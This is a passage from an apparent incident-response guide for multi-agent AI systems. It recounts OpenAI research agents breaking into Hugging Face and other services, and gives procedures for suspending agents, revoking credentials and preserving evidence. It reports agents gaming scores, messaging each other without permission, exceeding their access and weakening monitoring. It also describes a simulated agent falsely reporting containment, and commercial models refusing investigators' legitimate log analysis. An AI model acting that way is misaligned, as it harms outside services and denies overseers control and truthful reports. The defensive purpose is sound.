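Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July, the day it cut off the agents. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together or treated them as urgent. The agents had spread through its clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day.

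Hugging Face's investigators then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, but the models refused because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own servers. The analysis took hours, where it would usually have taken days. SANS, a security training organisation, concludes that responders need a model they have already tested and cannot rely on asking a provider for an exception instead.

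By 16 July, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries a Reuters investigation, identifies the agency as the FBI and says Hugging Face made the report before OpenAI alerted the company. Neither source gives the exact day of the report.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July but did not realise that they had the same problem. OpenAI had read the disclosure and, as a Hugging Face customer, wanted to know whether the attacker had reached its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later.

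On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this exchange was when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same attack. This was nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face ended it. OpenAI told the public about the attack the next day.

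Reuters' sources gave a similar account in July, although they could not say why OpenAI had examined its logs. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to name them. The technical report later confirmed most of the sequence and identified the alert of 19 July as the trigger.

### Other platforms

In a 28 July update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used exposed credentials during the attack to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. They had entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents took control of a customer's application on Modal and stored files in an account at a company it calls "Organization 1". Modal says its own platform was not compromised, and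 OpenAI found no harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account.

### The five times for each company

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 July, 00:06, when agents reached the internet again |
| **Detection** | Probably 13 July; time of the first signal not public | 19 July, 12:03 |
| **Declaration** | Not public | Not public |
| **Containment** | 13 July, by 14:14 | Began 19 July, 17:37; completion not stated |
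| **Notification** | Modal: 13 July. Law enforcement: by 16 July. Public: 16 July | Hugging Face: 20 July. Public: 21 July. Other services and authorities: no dates in its accounts of the attack |

Two of these entries make the companies' detection look faster than it was. Detection counts from the first signal, so Hugging Face's entry should be a date before 13 July. OpenAI's date of 19 July is correct only if the July attack counts as a new event. If it was a continuation of what began in May, an internal team detected it in late May and the security tool detected it again on 27 June.

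It is unclear when OpenAI's containment was complete. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

### What a response plan could have changed

The best opportunity to intervene came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff already knew that agents were exchanging messages and probing the internal network. This was at least level 3 on the severity scale proposed above, because the activity was still going on. Pausing the run would have delayed a test. The staff apparently had no rule that unsanctioned communication between agents counts as an incident.

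Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI repaired the server without finding out what the agents had been using it for. Better repairs might not have been enough, because agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw soon after the tests resumed. But a plan could have required the team from May and the on-call staff from June to brief whoever approved the restart. That person would have had reason to keep the tests suspended, or at least to watch for a new message board.

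A third opportunity came in the three days between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is stronger evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of the same attack than that they would catch a new kind.

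Hugging Face could have limited the damage by acting on its signals over the weekend. SANS notes that the agents' early probes were each too minor to trigger escalation. It recommends planting decoys, such as fake accounts and credentials, because any use of one is strong evidence of an intruder. A closer exchange between Hugging Face and OpenAI on 17 July would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop its remaining agents two days earlier.

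The attack also had causes that no response plan could have addressed. The agents exploited flaws that neither company knew about. The tests included tasks that may have been impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. OpenAI also ran the agents without the instructions and software that surround its public models. In later tests, it found that those instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. At Hugging Face, a configuration error made several clusters accessible with a single stolen credential.

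### OpenAI's explanation and planned changes

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and attributes it to four behaviours by the agents: cheating to earn a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on each other's goals. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security.

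The technical report also calls the attack an outlier, produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but OpenAI's own record makes that hard to accept in full. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in both training and tests, and on 19 July a different internal model exploited access that earlier agents had left behind.

Most of the planned changes to incident response deal with authority and speed. OpenAI is writing rules for which signals staff must escalate and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It aims to have its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That allows up to an hour, which would probably have been quick enough in July, when 53 agents took three hours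 to start posting. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

An OpenAI speaker told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 26 August, OpenAI had paused one stage of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

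### The critics and California's lawsuit

Critics have focused on how slowly OpenAI noticed the attack and how much it disclosed. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) told its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter on 31 July that OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation asked in the Reuters story whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or not known how to contain it. The technical report suggests that both were partly true, because OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests, and staff who saw the earlier activity let it continue.

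Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he still asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published its full report a month later. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had also failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters revealed it.

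Some security specialists doubted OpenAI's account for a different reason. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat talk of dangerously powerful models as marketing until someone independent had confirmed it. METR has since confirmed the scale of the attack and the coordination between agents. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the public still depends largely on the company's account of it.

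On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI's publications contain evidence for and against this claim. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal server in July. OpenAI conceded in its blog post of 26 August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report of the same day used "could have". In OpenAI's favour, the agents relied on previously unknown flaws, and the on-call staff in June had seen them move only within OpenAI's own network.

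## Suspending the agents

In July, OpenAI was late to start suspending its agents and missed one version of the model. Parts of a system are easy to miss because an agent has no single off switch. The model may run on one company's computers and the agent's software on another's. The agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems) and its queued jobs are separate from both. Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring around them, so the controls for suspending them must be on systems and accounts that no agent can reach.

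### The suspension procedure

The steps below are listed roughly from quickest to slowest. If money is leaving or a machine is moving, staff should begin with step 2.

1. **Stop new tasks.** Staff close the queues, inboxes and forms through which people and programs give the agents work. Tasks already under way continue, so the planning agent would still finish ordering its 40,000 seals. Requests that arrive in the meantime pile up, and senders who hear nothing may send them twice.
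2. **Block actions with outside effects**, such as payments, orders, emails and commands to machines. The block belongs in a gateway, a checkpoint program that every tool call must pass through, because an instruction to the agents depends on their obeying it. Agents can still read and calculate, which lets staff see what they attempt. The gateway misses any route around it, as well as internal actions such as writing to shared memory. It can also leave transactions half finished.
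3. **Cut messages between agents** and make shared memory read-only. The error then stops reaching new agents through those channels, but the agents that already have it keep it. Channels that nobody knows about stay open, and so do the attachments that employees forward to each other. Any agent that checks another's work loses contact too, which is a reason to block outside actions first.
4. **Revoke credentials.** An agent that gets past the gateway then finds other systems closed to it. Some systems check a credential only when a session begins, so sessions already open may survive. Other programs that use the same account stop working.
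5. **Halt queued and scheduled jobs.** NHIMG, a website on the security of machine identities, lists scheduled jobs, event triggers and the programs that pick up waiting tasks. This step misses jobs that an outsider holds, such as a payment the bank will make tomorrow. Pausing a whole scheduler may also stop backups or payroll, so each job needs a label that shows which agent created it.
6. **Find every copy and sub-agent.** Staff compare the orchestrator's list with the cloud host's list of running programs and the model provider's record of calls. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to map in advance the ways an agent could persist, especially channels for copying a model or running it unmonitored. Copies on other organisations' computers may appear on none of these lists. Ending a copy destroys its unsaved work and possibly evidence.
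7. **Confirm that activity has ceased**, using records that the agents cannot write, such as the bank's list of payments. Google Cloud offers a tool that shows when a program's accounts and keys last made a request. An hour of silence is no proof if one of the jobs runs every night. This step breaks nothing, but it prolongs the stoppage.

### Revoking credentials in the right order

Ending an agent's process does not revoke its access. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists ending the process without also revoking access as a common mistake, because the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions. The restart may be automatic, since many systems relaunch any program that stops unexpectedly.

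NHIMG recommends stopping the issue of new tokens first, then cancelling the sessions and keys in use. Staff then disable the agent's service account (an account for a program rather than a person) and remove any links to other systems that could restore access. If they cancelled the keys first, the agent might obtain new ones. Elsewhere, NHIMG advises ending the live session before revoking anything. This order suits an agent that is currently doing harm, as long as nothing relaunches it before its tokens stop working.

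Shared accounts make it hard to revoke one agent's access. NHIMG warns that revocation may stop one agent while related agents keep the same access. If the factory's planning and payment agents share a bank login, and staff remove only the payment agent's right to use it, the planning agent can still pay. Cancelling the login stops both agents, along with the payroll program if it uses the same one. Separate credentials let staff cut off one agent without stopping the others. Staff also have to check whether other systems have stored the agent's authority. A supplier's website, for example, may keep filling a standing order after staff suspend the agent that placed it.

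Google Cloud tells customers to disable a suspect service account first, and to delete it only when they are confident that this is safe. This order is sensible because staff can re-enable a disabled account if an essential program turns out to depend on it.

Research offers little help with this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers and judged the field relatively mature in describing attacks but weak in revoking agents' permissions. Eleven of the papers presented attacks, twelve presented defences and only two dealt with operations.

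### Why sub-agents outlive their orchestrator

A sub-agent often runs as a separate program with its own permissions. Once it has its task, it plans and acts in its own loop and may need the orchestrator only to receive the result. The sub-agent can therefore keep working after the orchestrator stops, even though nothing will receive its result.

Suppose an orchestrator launches three agents, and each of them launches four more, for a total of 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 agents. Ending only the orchestrator leaves 15 running, and ending the three agents it launched as well leaves 12.

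A delegation tree shows which agent launched which, with the orchestrator at the root. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes a default rule under which an agent's direct parent or the root may end it. If both have stopped, no agent in the tree has the authority to end it. Real systems may not follow this rule. The paper analyses one in which a sub-agent can end a sibling, so a faulty agent could shut down the one that checks its work. Staff therefore need a way to end any agent directly from outside the tree.

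Reid and colleagues propose recursive shutdown, in which stopping an agent also stops everything it launched. When staff do this by hand, the orchestrator may replace sub-agents that are stopped before it, but stopping the orchestrator first may lose the only list of what it launched. Staff should therefore block new launches, copy the list, and then stop each agent only after the agents it launched. They can stop searching for agents when two counts in a row find no new ones.

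Reid and colleagues also suggest time limits, which help with agents that staff miss. If a sub-agent's credentials expire after ten minutes unless its parent renews them, an orphaned sub-agent loses access within ten minutes. But a long, harmless task also fails if the parent agent stalls.

### A half-finished payment

Stopping an agent mid-task can itself cause damage. Suppose staff catch the seal order early and shut down the payment agent while it is paying the $48,000. To make a payment, the agent enters it in the factory's ledger as "pending", sends an instruction to the bank, receives the bank's confirmation and changes the entry to "paid".

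| When the agent stops | At the bank | In the ledger | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the instruction | No payment | Pending | Cancel the entry |
| After the instruction, before the confirmation | Unknown | Pending | Ask the bank before doing anything else |
| After the confirmation, before it updates the ledger | $48,000 paid | Pending | Correct the ledger and try to recover the money |
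| After it updates the ledger | $48,000 paid | Paid | Try to recover the money |

The ledger looks the same in the first three cases, so a clerk who takes over and pays every pending item could send a second $48,000.

A common safeguard is a unique payment number that the agent creates before it contacts the bank. If the bank refuses to process the same number twice, a repeated instruction does no harm, and staff can use the number to ask what happened to the original instruction. This works only if the number is stored outside the agent and whoever takes over the payment reuses it.

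If staff hold a payment at a gateway instead of ending the agent, the agent may receive no confirmation and send the instruction again. Two payments may then be waiting when staff release the queue. The gateway should reject duplicates and notify the agent that the payment is on hold.

An agent halfway through updating stock records should probably finish the update before it is suspended, but one about to make a mistaken payment should be stopped before it does. For each kind of task, the plan should identify the last point at which an interruption leaves nothing to repair. For a payment, that point is just before the instruction goes to the bank.

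### Grades of suspension

A plan needs names for the steps between removing one tool and shutting down all the agents, so that nobody has to invent them during an incident. One possible scale has five grades.

| Grade | What staff suspend | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One tool | The payment agent can read invoices but cannot pay |
| 2 | One agent and everything it launched | The payment agent stops, and a person pays urgent bills |
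| 3 | One workflow | Purchasing, planning and payment stop, and shared memory becomes read-only |
| 4 | Every agent that shares the suspect model, memory or credentials | Customer service stops too, because it uses the same model |
| 5 | All agents | Staff end every running copy and revoke every credential |

As a rule, staff should choose the lowest grade that covers everything the failure may have reached and that takes effect before the next irreversible action. If two grades seem reasonable, staff can compare their expected costs, *C* + *pL*, where *C* is the cost of the suspension, *p* is the chance that the failure continues despite it, and *L* is the loss if it does.

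Suppose *L* is $48,000. Grade 1 costs $2,000, but there is a 25% chance that the bad price is already driving other agents, so the expected cost is 2,000 + 0.25 × 48,000 = $14,000. Grade 3 costs $6,000 and leaves a 5% chance, for an expected cost of $8,400. Grade 5 costs $40,000 and leaves a 1% chance, for an expected cost of $40,480. Grade 3 is the best choice because its expected cost is lowest. If an engineer then shows that the error has probably not spread, and *p* for grade 1 falls to 5%, the expected cost of grade 1 drops to $4,400 and staff can step down to it.

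Nobody will have exact figures during an incident. The calculation is more useful beforehand, when managers can estimate what each grade would cost.

The severity level of an incident does not determine the grade of suspension. If an agent is about to open a valve beside a worker, that is a level 4 incident on the scale proposed earlier, but the quickest remedy may be a grade 1 suspension that removes its control of the valve. When staff do not know how far a failure has spread, they can hold the outside actions of many agents before ending any of them. A broad hold interrupts more work at first, but staff can lift it within minutes, whereas an agent that is ended may lose everything it had not saved.

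### Graduated containment in MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a similar ladder for software that supervises agents while they run. The researchers, who worked at the bank Barclays, argue that an abrupt stop can set off a cascade itself. A trading agent that stops halfway may leave the bank without the offsetting trades that limit its losses, and blocking an agent that oversees risk may leave a whole trading desk unsupervised. Their framework therefore has four levels of containment:

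1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person must approve high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment in which its tools return realistic but fake results.

MI9 shuts down an agent only if a violation is critical and these levels fail to reduce the risk. It can also extend restrictions on an agent's tools to the agent's sub-agents, which could otherwise do the forbidden work for it.

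The second level would be a poor choice for the seal order, because the current task is the mistaken payment. At the fourth level, an isolated payment agent would receive a fake confirmation, and if it could still write to shared memory, other agents would plan around a payment that never happened. So isolation has to cover the agent's messages and memory as well as its tools.

MI9 responds more forcefully to more independent agents. It scores an agent from 0 to 3 on each of twelve criteria, covering its autonomy, adaptability and continuity between sessions, and divides the total by 36 to get an index. A simple payment agent with 9 points would score 0.25 and fall in the lowest of four tiers, even though it moves money. An organisation that adopts the index should therefore also weigh the possible damage, and Wang and colleagues suggest business impact as one factor.

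MI9 was tested on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and compared with two combinations of existing tools. Each combination paired a program that enforces rules with either OpenTelemetry, which records software activity, or LangSmith, which records what agents do. One of Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and, in a separate run, judged the results. A second Gemini model produced the logs.

| | MI9 | OpenTelemetry combination | LangSmith combination |
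|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations detected** | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| **Violations with an earlier warning signal** | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| **Attempts blocked** | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected nearly every violation but blocked fewer than three in five attempts. A payment that gets through is a loss even if the system detects it, so the blocking rate matters more for containment. The test involved no live agents and did not measure whether the four levels preserved useful work, or whether gradual containment did less harm than an immediate stop, the main argument for the design. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation on live systems and that attackers could target the framework itself.

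### AIR and containment by the agent itself

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a response system of the same name on three working agents: one that wrote code, one that acted in a physical or simulated environment, and one that operated a computer. AIR checks for an incident after an agent uses a tool. A rule might, for example, forbid sensitive files in unprotected folders. If one is copied there, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends its original task. AIR then has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

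AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time both in repairing the damage and in preventing a repeat. These results are stronger evidence than MI9's synthetic logs, but they apply to a narrower problem. AIR runs inside a single agent's loop and relies on that agent to judge whether an incident has occurred and to carry out the response. That is reasonable when the agent has made an ordinary mistake and still follows instructions. But an agent that works from a wrong price may use the same price when it checks its own action, and a compromised agent may not cooperate at all.

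AIR's first check comes after the agent has acted, which also limits what it can contain. Staff can restore a misplaced file, but a payment may already have gone out. AIR is better suited to cleaning up reversible errors, with a gateway in front of irreversible actions.

### The wrong machine

A suspension can hit the wrong target and still be recorded as successful. In one simulation that Shekkizhar and colleagues published in October 2026, a team of agents responded to a break-in at a company. The lead agent reported containing a machine called vpn-gw-1, but the analyst agent had evidence that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2. The analyst pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to contain vpn-gw-2.

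The lead replied that it could not authorise a change of target. The analyst then filed its own report. In the text, it correctly named vpn-gw-2 and noted that nobody had confirmed its containment, but the field for the contained machine still read vpn-gw-1. The run scored 0.71 out of 1, although the final records identified the wrong machine as contained.

The researchers had given the lead agent a cover-up role, so the case does not show how often a team of honest agents would fail this way. But the wrong entry in the final report came from the analyst agent, even though it had found the right answer. A responder who read only that entry would have considered the incident contained.

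An incident form should therefore record the result of a test, such as whether the machine can still send traffic, instead of asking which machine somebody has contained. An unresolved objection should keep the incident open until a person has examined the evidence. In another simulation in the study, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the label had no technical effect and the agent in charge of the release shipped the package anyway. An order to stop has to change what the gateway or the credentials permit, so that it works even if the receiving agent disagrees.

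### Who can suspend what

Four parties may be able to stop an agent, and each sees a different part of the system.

| | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic trigger** | A tool or workflow, within seconds | Anything that its rule does not describe |
| **Operator on duty** | Any of the organisation's own agents | Agents that belong to suppliers or customers |
| **Model provider** | A customer's use of its model | Queued jobs that no longer need a model |
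| **Infrastructure host** | Programs and accounts on its computers | Copies elsewhere and the purpose of each program |

Automatic triggers are the fastest way to suspend an agent. AWS warns that an affected agent may keep operating for hours if quarantine depends entirely on people. It also recommends a manual override so that responders can isolate or restore an agent when a situation needs judgment. In MI9's example of a narrow trigger, the system registers a violation and escalates it if a bank transfer has no manager's approval within 60 seconds. For the payment agent, the trigger would have to hold the money during those 60 seconds, because an alert afterwards would come too late.

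Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that accidental and hostile failures need different responses. An accidental failure tends to end once something breaks the links between the systems, so automatic circuit breakers suit it, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. An AI system that works against its operators can adapt to each measure, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned escalation in which people authorise each stage. The paper covers catastrophic loss of control, but the distinction is also useful for smaller incidents. An automatic hold on outside actions helps with both kinds of failure, and people can make later decisions once they know which kind they face.

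Suspending an agent differs from halting trading on a stock exchange, which can still establish afterwards which trades went through. An agent that stops between the bank's confirmation and the ledger entry leaves two records that disagree. A circuit breaker for agents therefore needs to track the status of each transaction, or at least identify the ones staff have to check.

The operator on duty can usually see the consequences best and should have the main authority to suspend agents. That authority doesn't cover suppliers' agents, so the plan needs a phone number for someone at each supplier who can stop them.

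A model provider can stop the agents when the operator is unreachable or has not noticed the problem, but it may unknowingly interrupt an agent halfway through a payment. The agents may switch to a backup model from another company if the operator has set one up for outages. If the model's weights are public and the operator runs it on its own computers, the provider may have no way to stop it.

The infrastructure host can cut off an agent's computing resources. Google Cloud's procedure for a compromised agent identity is to save the logs of the affected resources, then delete the program that runs the agent. In July, Modal, whose platform neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled, was in a position to lock OpenAI's agents out of a customer's application. But a host may not know whether an unfamiliar program is a runaway agent or legitimate customer software, such as a payroll system.

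No general rule determines which of these parties must act first. NIST's November bulletin lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification. Until official guidance clarifies them, contracts have to specify who may stop which systems, whom they must warn and how quickly they must respond when contacted.

### Granting authority in advance

Federal advice in late 2026 favoured approving containment actions before an incident. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, CISA told organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, described the advice as a call for advance authorisation.

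The alert concerns attackers who use agents to break into networks. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. The alert does not discuss failures of an organisation's own agents, but its advice still applies to cascades because in both cases software acts faster than a chain of managers can reply. It does not set a time limit for containment or list the actions that organisations should approve.

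The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. A ten-minute wait for approval would use up about a third of that time. The guide is part of Countershift, an FBI programme that its director publicised on 1 December, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

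The FBI recommends deciding beforehand which protective measures software triggers automatically, which a responder may use immediately, and which need a decision from whoever is in charge of the service. In the factory, the rule against implausibly low prices could hold an order automatically. The operator on duty could use grades 1 to 3 without approval, but grades 4 and 5 would need the incident commander's approval unless someone is in danger or the commander fails to answer within a few minutes.

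An operator with advance authority to suspend the agents may stop them needlessly, which also does harm. Waiting for a manager's approval can prevent this, but a real cascade does more damage in the meantime. Let *a* be the chance that the cascade is real, *r* the loss per minute if it is, and *w* the minutes that approval takes. Waiting then adds an average loss of *arw*. Let *q* be the chance that the manager recognises a false alarm, and *C* the loss from a needless stop. Waiting then avoids an average loss of (1 − *a*)*qC*. The operator should have authority in advance when *arw* is larger than (1 − *a*)*qC*.

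Suppose that *a* is 30%, *r* is $1,000, *w* is ten minutes and *q* is 50%. Waiting costs 0.3 × 1,000 × 10 = $3,000. If a hold on payments costs $2,000, waiting saves only 0.7 × 0.5 × 2,000 = $700, so the operator should act alone. If shutting down all agents costs $40,000, waiting saves $14,000, so the ten-minute wait is justified. But if the loss rises to $10,000 a minute, waiting costs $30,000, and the operator should be free to shut down all agents alone.

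Such estimates are only as accurate as the figures for *C*, so CISA's word "tested" matters as much as "preapproved". An organisation that has never suspended its payment agent doesn't know what else will stop when it does. The FBI suggests a small test that any organisation can copy. Staff choose one essential service and two protections. After trying each protection, they repeat an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, to see whether the service still works. A test on the factory's payment agent would show whether cancelling the agent's bank login also stops payroll. If it does, the operator should not have authority to cancel that login until the agent and payroll have separate accounts.

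## Capturing message logs and other evidence

After a suspension, staff have to find out what the agents did, which systems received the error and whether any of it remains in them. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) says that security teams can list what an agent is allowed to do, and asks whether they can prove what it did. For the mispriced seals, the factory would have to prove that the payment agent paid on the planning agent's order, that the order rested on a price of $1.20, and that the price came from the supplier's file. Each fact is in a different log, and some of the evidence disappears when staff stop the agents.

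### What to save and how soon it disappears

According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in four other countries describe a multi-agent system as a set of agents, each with its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and outputs. An investigator needs a record of each of these, plus the records of the computers and networks on which the agents ran. The table lists the evidence in the order staff should save it, starting with the most short-lived. The lifespans are rough guides, and a plan should replace them with each system's actual lifespans.

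| Evidence | What it shows | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **Working state of a running agent:** the text the model is working from, unfinished tool calls, open connections | What the agent was about to do | Within seconds as the agent moves on, or when it stops |
| **Temporary files on a disposable machine** | Scripts and notes the agent made for its own use | When the machine resets |
| **Queued messages and shared memory** | What other agents were about to receive or rely on | When an agent collects or overwrites them |
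| **Identities and permissions:** open sessions, access rights, which agent launched which | What each agent was able to do, and on whose authority | When a session expires or staff revoke it |
| **Message log:** prompts, messages between agents, tool calls and their results | How the error travelled | After days or months, when the system deletes old logs |
| **Network and host records** | Connections and programs missing from the agents' own logs | After days or months |
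| **Versions of the model, standing instructions and software** | Which system actually ran | At the next update, unless somebody wrote them down |
| **Outsiders' records,** such as the bank's list of payments | What happened outside the organisation | After months or years, as the outsider decides |

Staff should record an agent's permissions before revoking them, because afterwards the system may show only that the agent has no access. They should also record which credential the agent used, but not the password or key itself, because anyone who reads the evidence file could use it.

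The message log has to include the model's outputs as well as its inputs. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an investigator with only the prompts cannot reliably regenerate what the planning agent wrote that morning. Pan and colleagues advise organisations to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, because test results from the old configuration may no longer apply to the new one. They also want each item in an agent's memory to record where it came from and on what authority. If the note in the factory's shared memory had listed the price file as its source, staff could have found the decimal point error quickly.

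Evidence is especially hard to preserve on disposable machines. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, warns that data on virtual machines may not persist, which makes it harder to keep evidence that a court will accept. In the Hugging Face case, METR estimated that container resets had erased the records of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity from after they found the message board. Some transcripts also broke off early. The only reliable remedy is to send each record to another machine as soon as it is created.

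Storing all this costs little compared with reading it. At about four characters per token (the unit of text a model processes), a transcript of five million tokens takes up 20 megabytes. At that size, the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied would fit on a memory stick, but METR used about $400,000 worth of AI credits over six days, largely to read them. An organisation that is unsure what it will need should therefore err on the side of saving more, within the limits of privacy law.

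### Evidence and shutdown

The order in which NIST, NSA and CISA number their practices is a poor reason to delay blocking an unwanted payment until someone has copied the logs. The agencies list evidence collection as practice 5 and the shutdown of unwanted activity as practice 6. Hale presents these as a sequence, in which organisations collect, retain and analyse evidence, "then" shut the activity down. However, the agencies' overview only numbers the two practices, and their introduction tells organisations to apply all ten continuously throughout the incident. In practice 1, the agencies also advise operators to build mechanisms that block or end agent activity rapidly.

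Ten minutes spent copying files before suspending agents can turn 31 affected agents into 127 at the rate of spread in the earlier example, where each newly affected agent passes the error to two more within five minutes. There is a better reason to wait in ordinary break-ins. Security Magazine reports that a joint cybersecurity advisory lists common responder mistakes, including acting on affected systems too early, which may alert the intruders and lead them to change tactics, and resetting passwords when the intruders probably have others. The accidental price has no intruder behind it to alert. Agents that work around their limits might adapt, but they also do more damage every minute they run.

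Staff can avoid much of the conflict between stopping an agent and preserving evidence by first blocking its outside actions. A payment agent that can no longer make payments still has its working state, which staff can copy. Many hosts can also freeze a virtual machine, which stops the program but preserves the contents of its memory. The following rule uses the four severity levels proposed earlier, and its time limits are examples.

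| Severity | What staff do | Longest delay before they end the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: watch** | Copy the agent's state and logs while a person watches it, then suspend it if necessary | 30 minutes |
| **Level 2: limited** | Block outside actions and messages between agents, copy the evidence in the order given above, then end the affected agents | 15 minutes |
| **Level 3: serious** | Block outside actions at once, freeze the machines that the host can freeze, copy what time allows and end the rest | 5 minutes |
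| **Level 4: critical** | Stop the harmful action by the fastest means and collect whatever remains | None |

If the failure keeps spreading after the block, staff should follow the row for level 4, whatever its initial level. One person should stop the agents while another saves evidence, so that neither job delays the other. Better still, a single command can block an agent's actions and start copying the evidence to storage that no agent can reach.

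Staff can also lose evidence after the danger has passed. On 6 July, OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online, which erased the messages its agents had left there. A team in that position can copy the disk while the server is still offline, which only delays the restart.

### Rebuilding one sequence from many logs

The factory's investigators would have a log from each agent, one from the gateway, one from each host and a statement from the bank. To match entries from the same job, they need a shared trace identifier, a number that the orchestrator creates when the job begins and attaches to every message, tool call and payment in it. They can then retrieve the whole job by searching every log for that number. Each step also has its own number and is logged with the number of the step that led to it.

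This works only while the failure stays within one job. The next round of planning is a new job with a new identifier, but it reads the old price from shared memory. Staff can connect the two jobs only if the note in memory carries the identifier of the job that wrote it. Messages on an unsanctioned channel probably carry no identifier.

Sorting the entries by timestamp is also unreliable, because computers' clocks drift apart. For example, the purchasing agent's clock might be right while the planning agent's is three minutes slow and the payment agent's is one minute fast.

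| Event | True time | Logged time | Counter | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Purchasing sends the price of $1.20 to planning | 9:05:00 | 9:05:00 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| **B.** Planning receives the price | 9:05:01 | 9:02:01 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| **C.** Planning sends the order to payment | 9:06:00 | 9:03:00 | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| **D.** Payment receives the order | 9:06:01 | 9:07:01 | 4 | (1, 2, 1) |
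| **E.** Payment pays | 9:06:30 | 9:07:30 | 5 | (1, 2, 2) |
| **F.** Purchasing opens another supplier's file | 9:06:10 | 9:06:10 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |

Sorted by logged time, the events are B, C, A, F, D, E. The planning agent seems to have ordered 40,000 seals two minutes before the purchasing agent sent it the low price, so an investigator would look for the fault in the wrong agent.

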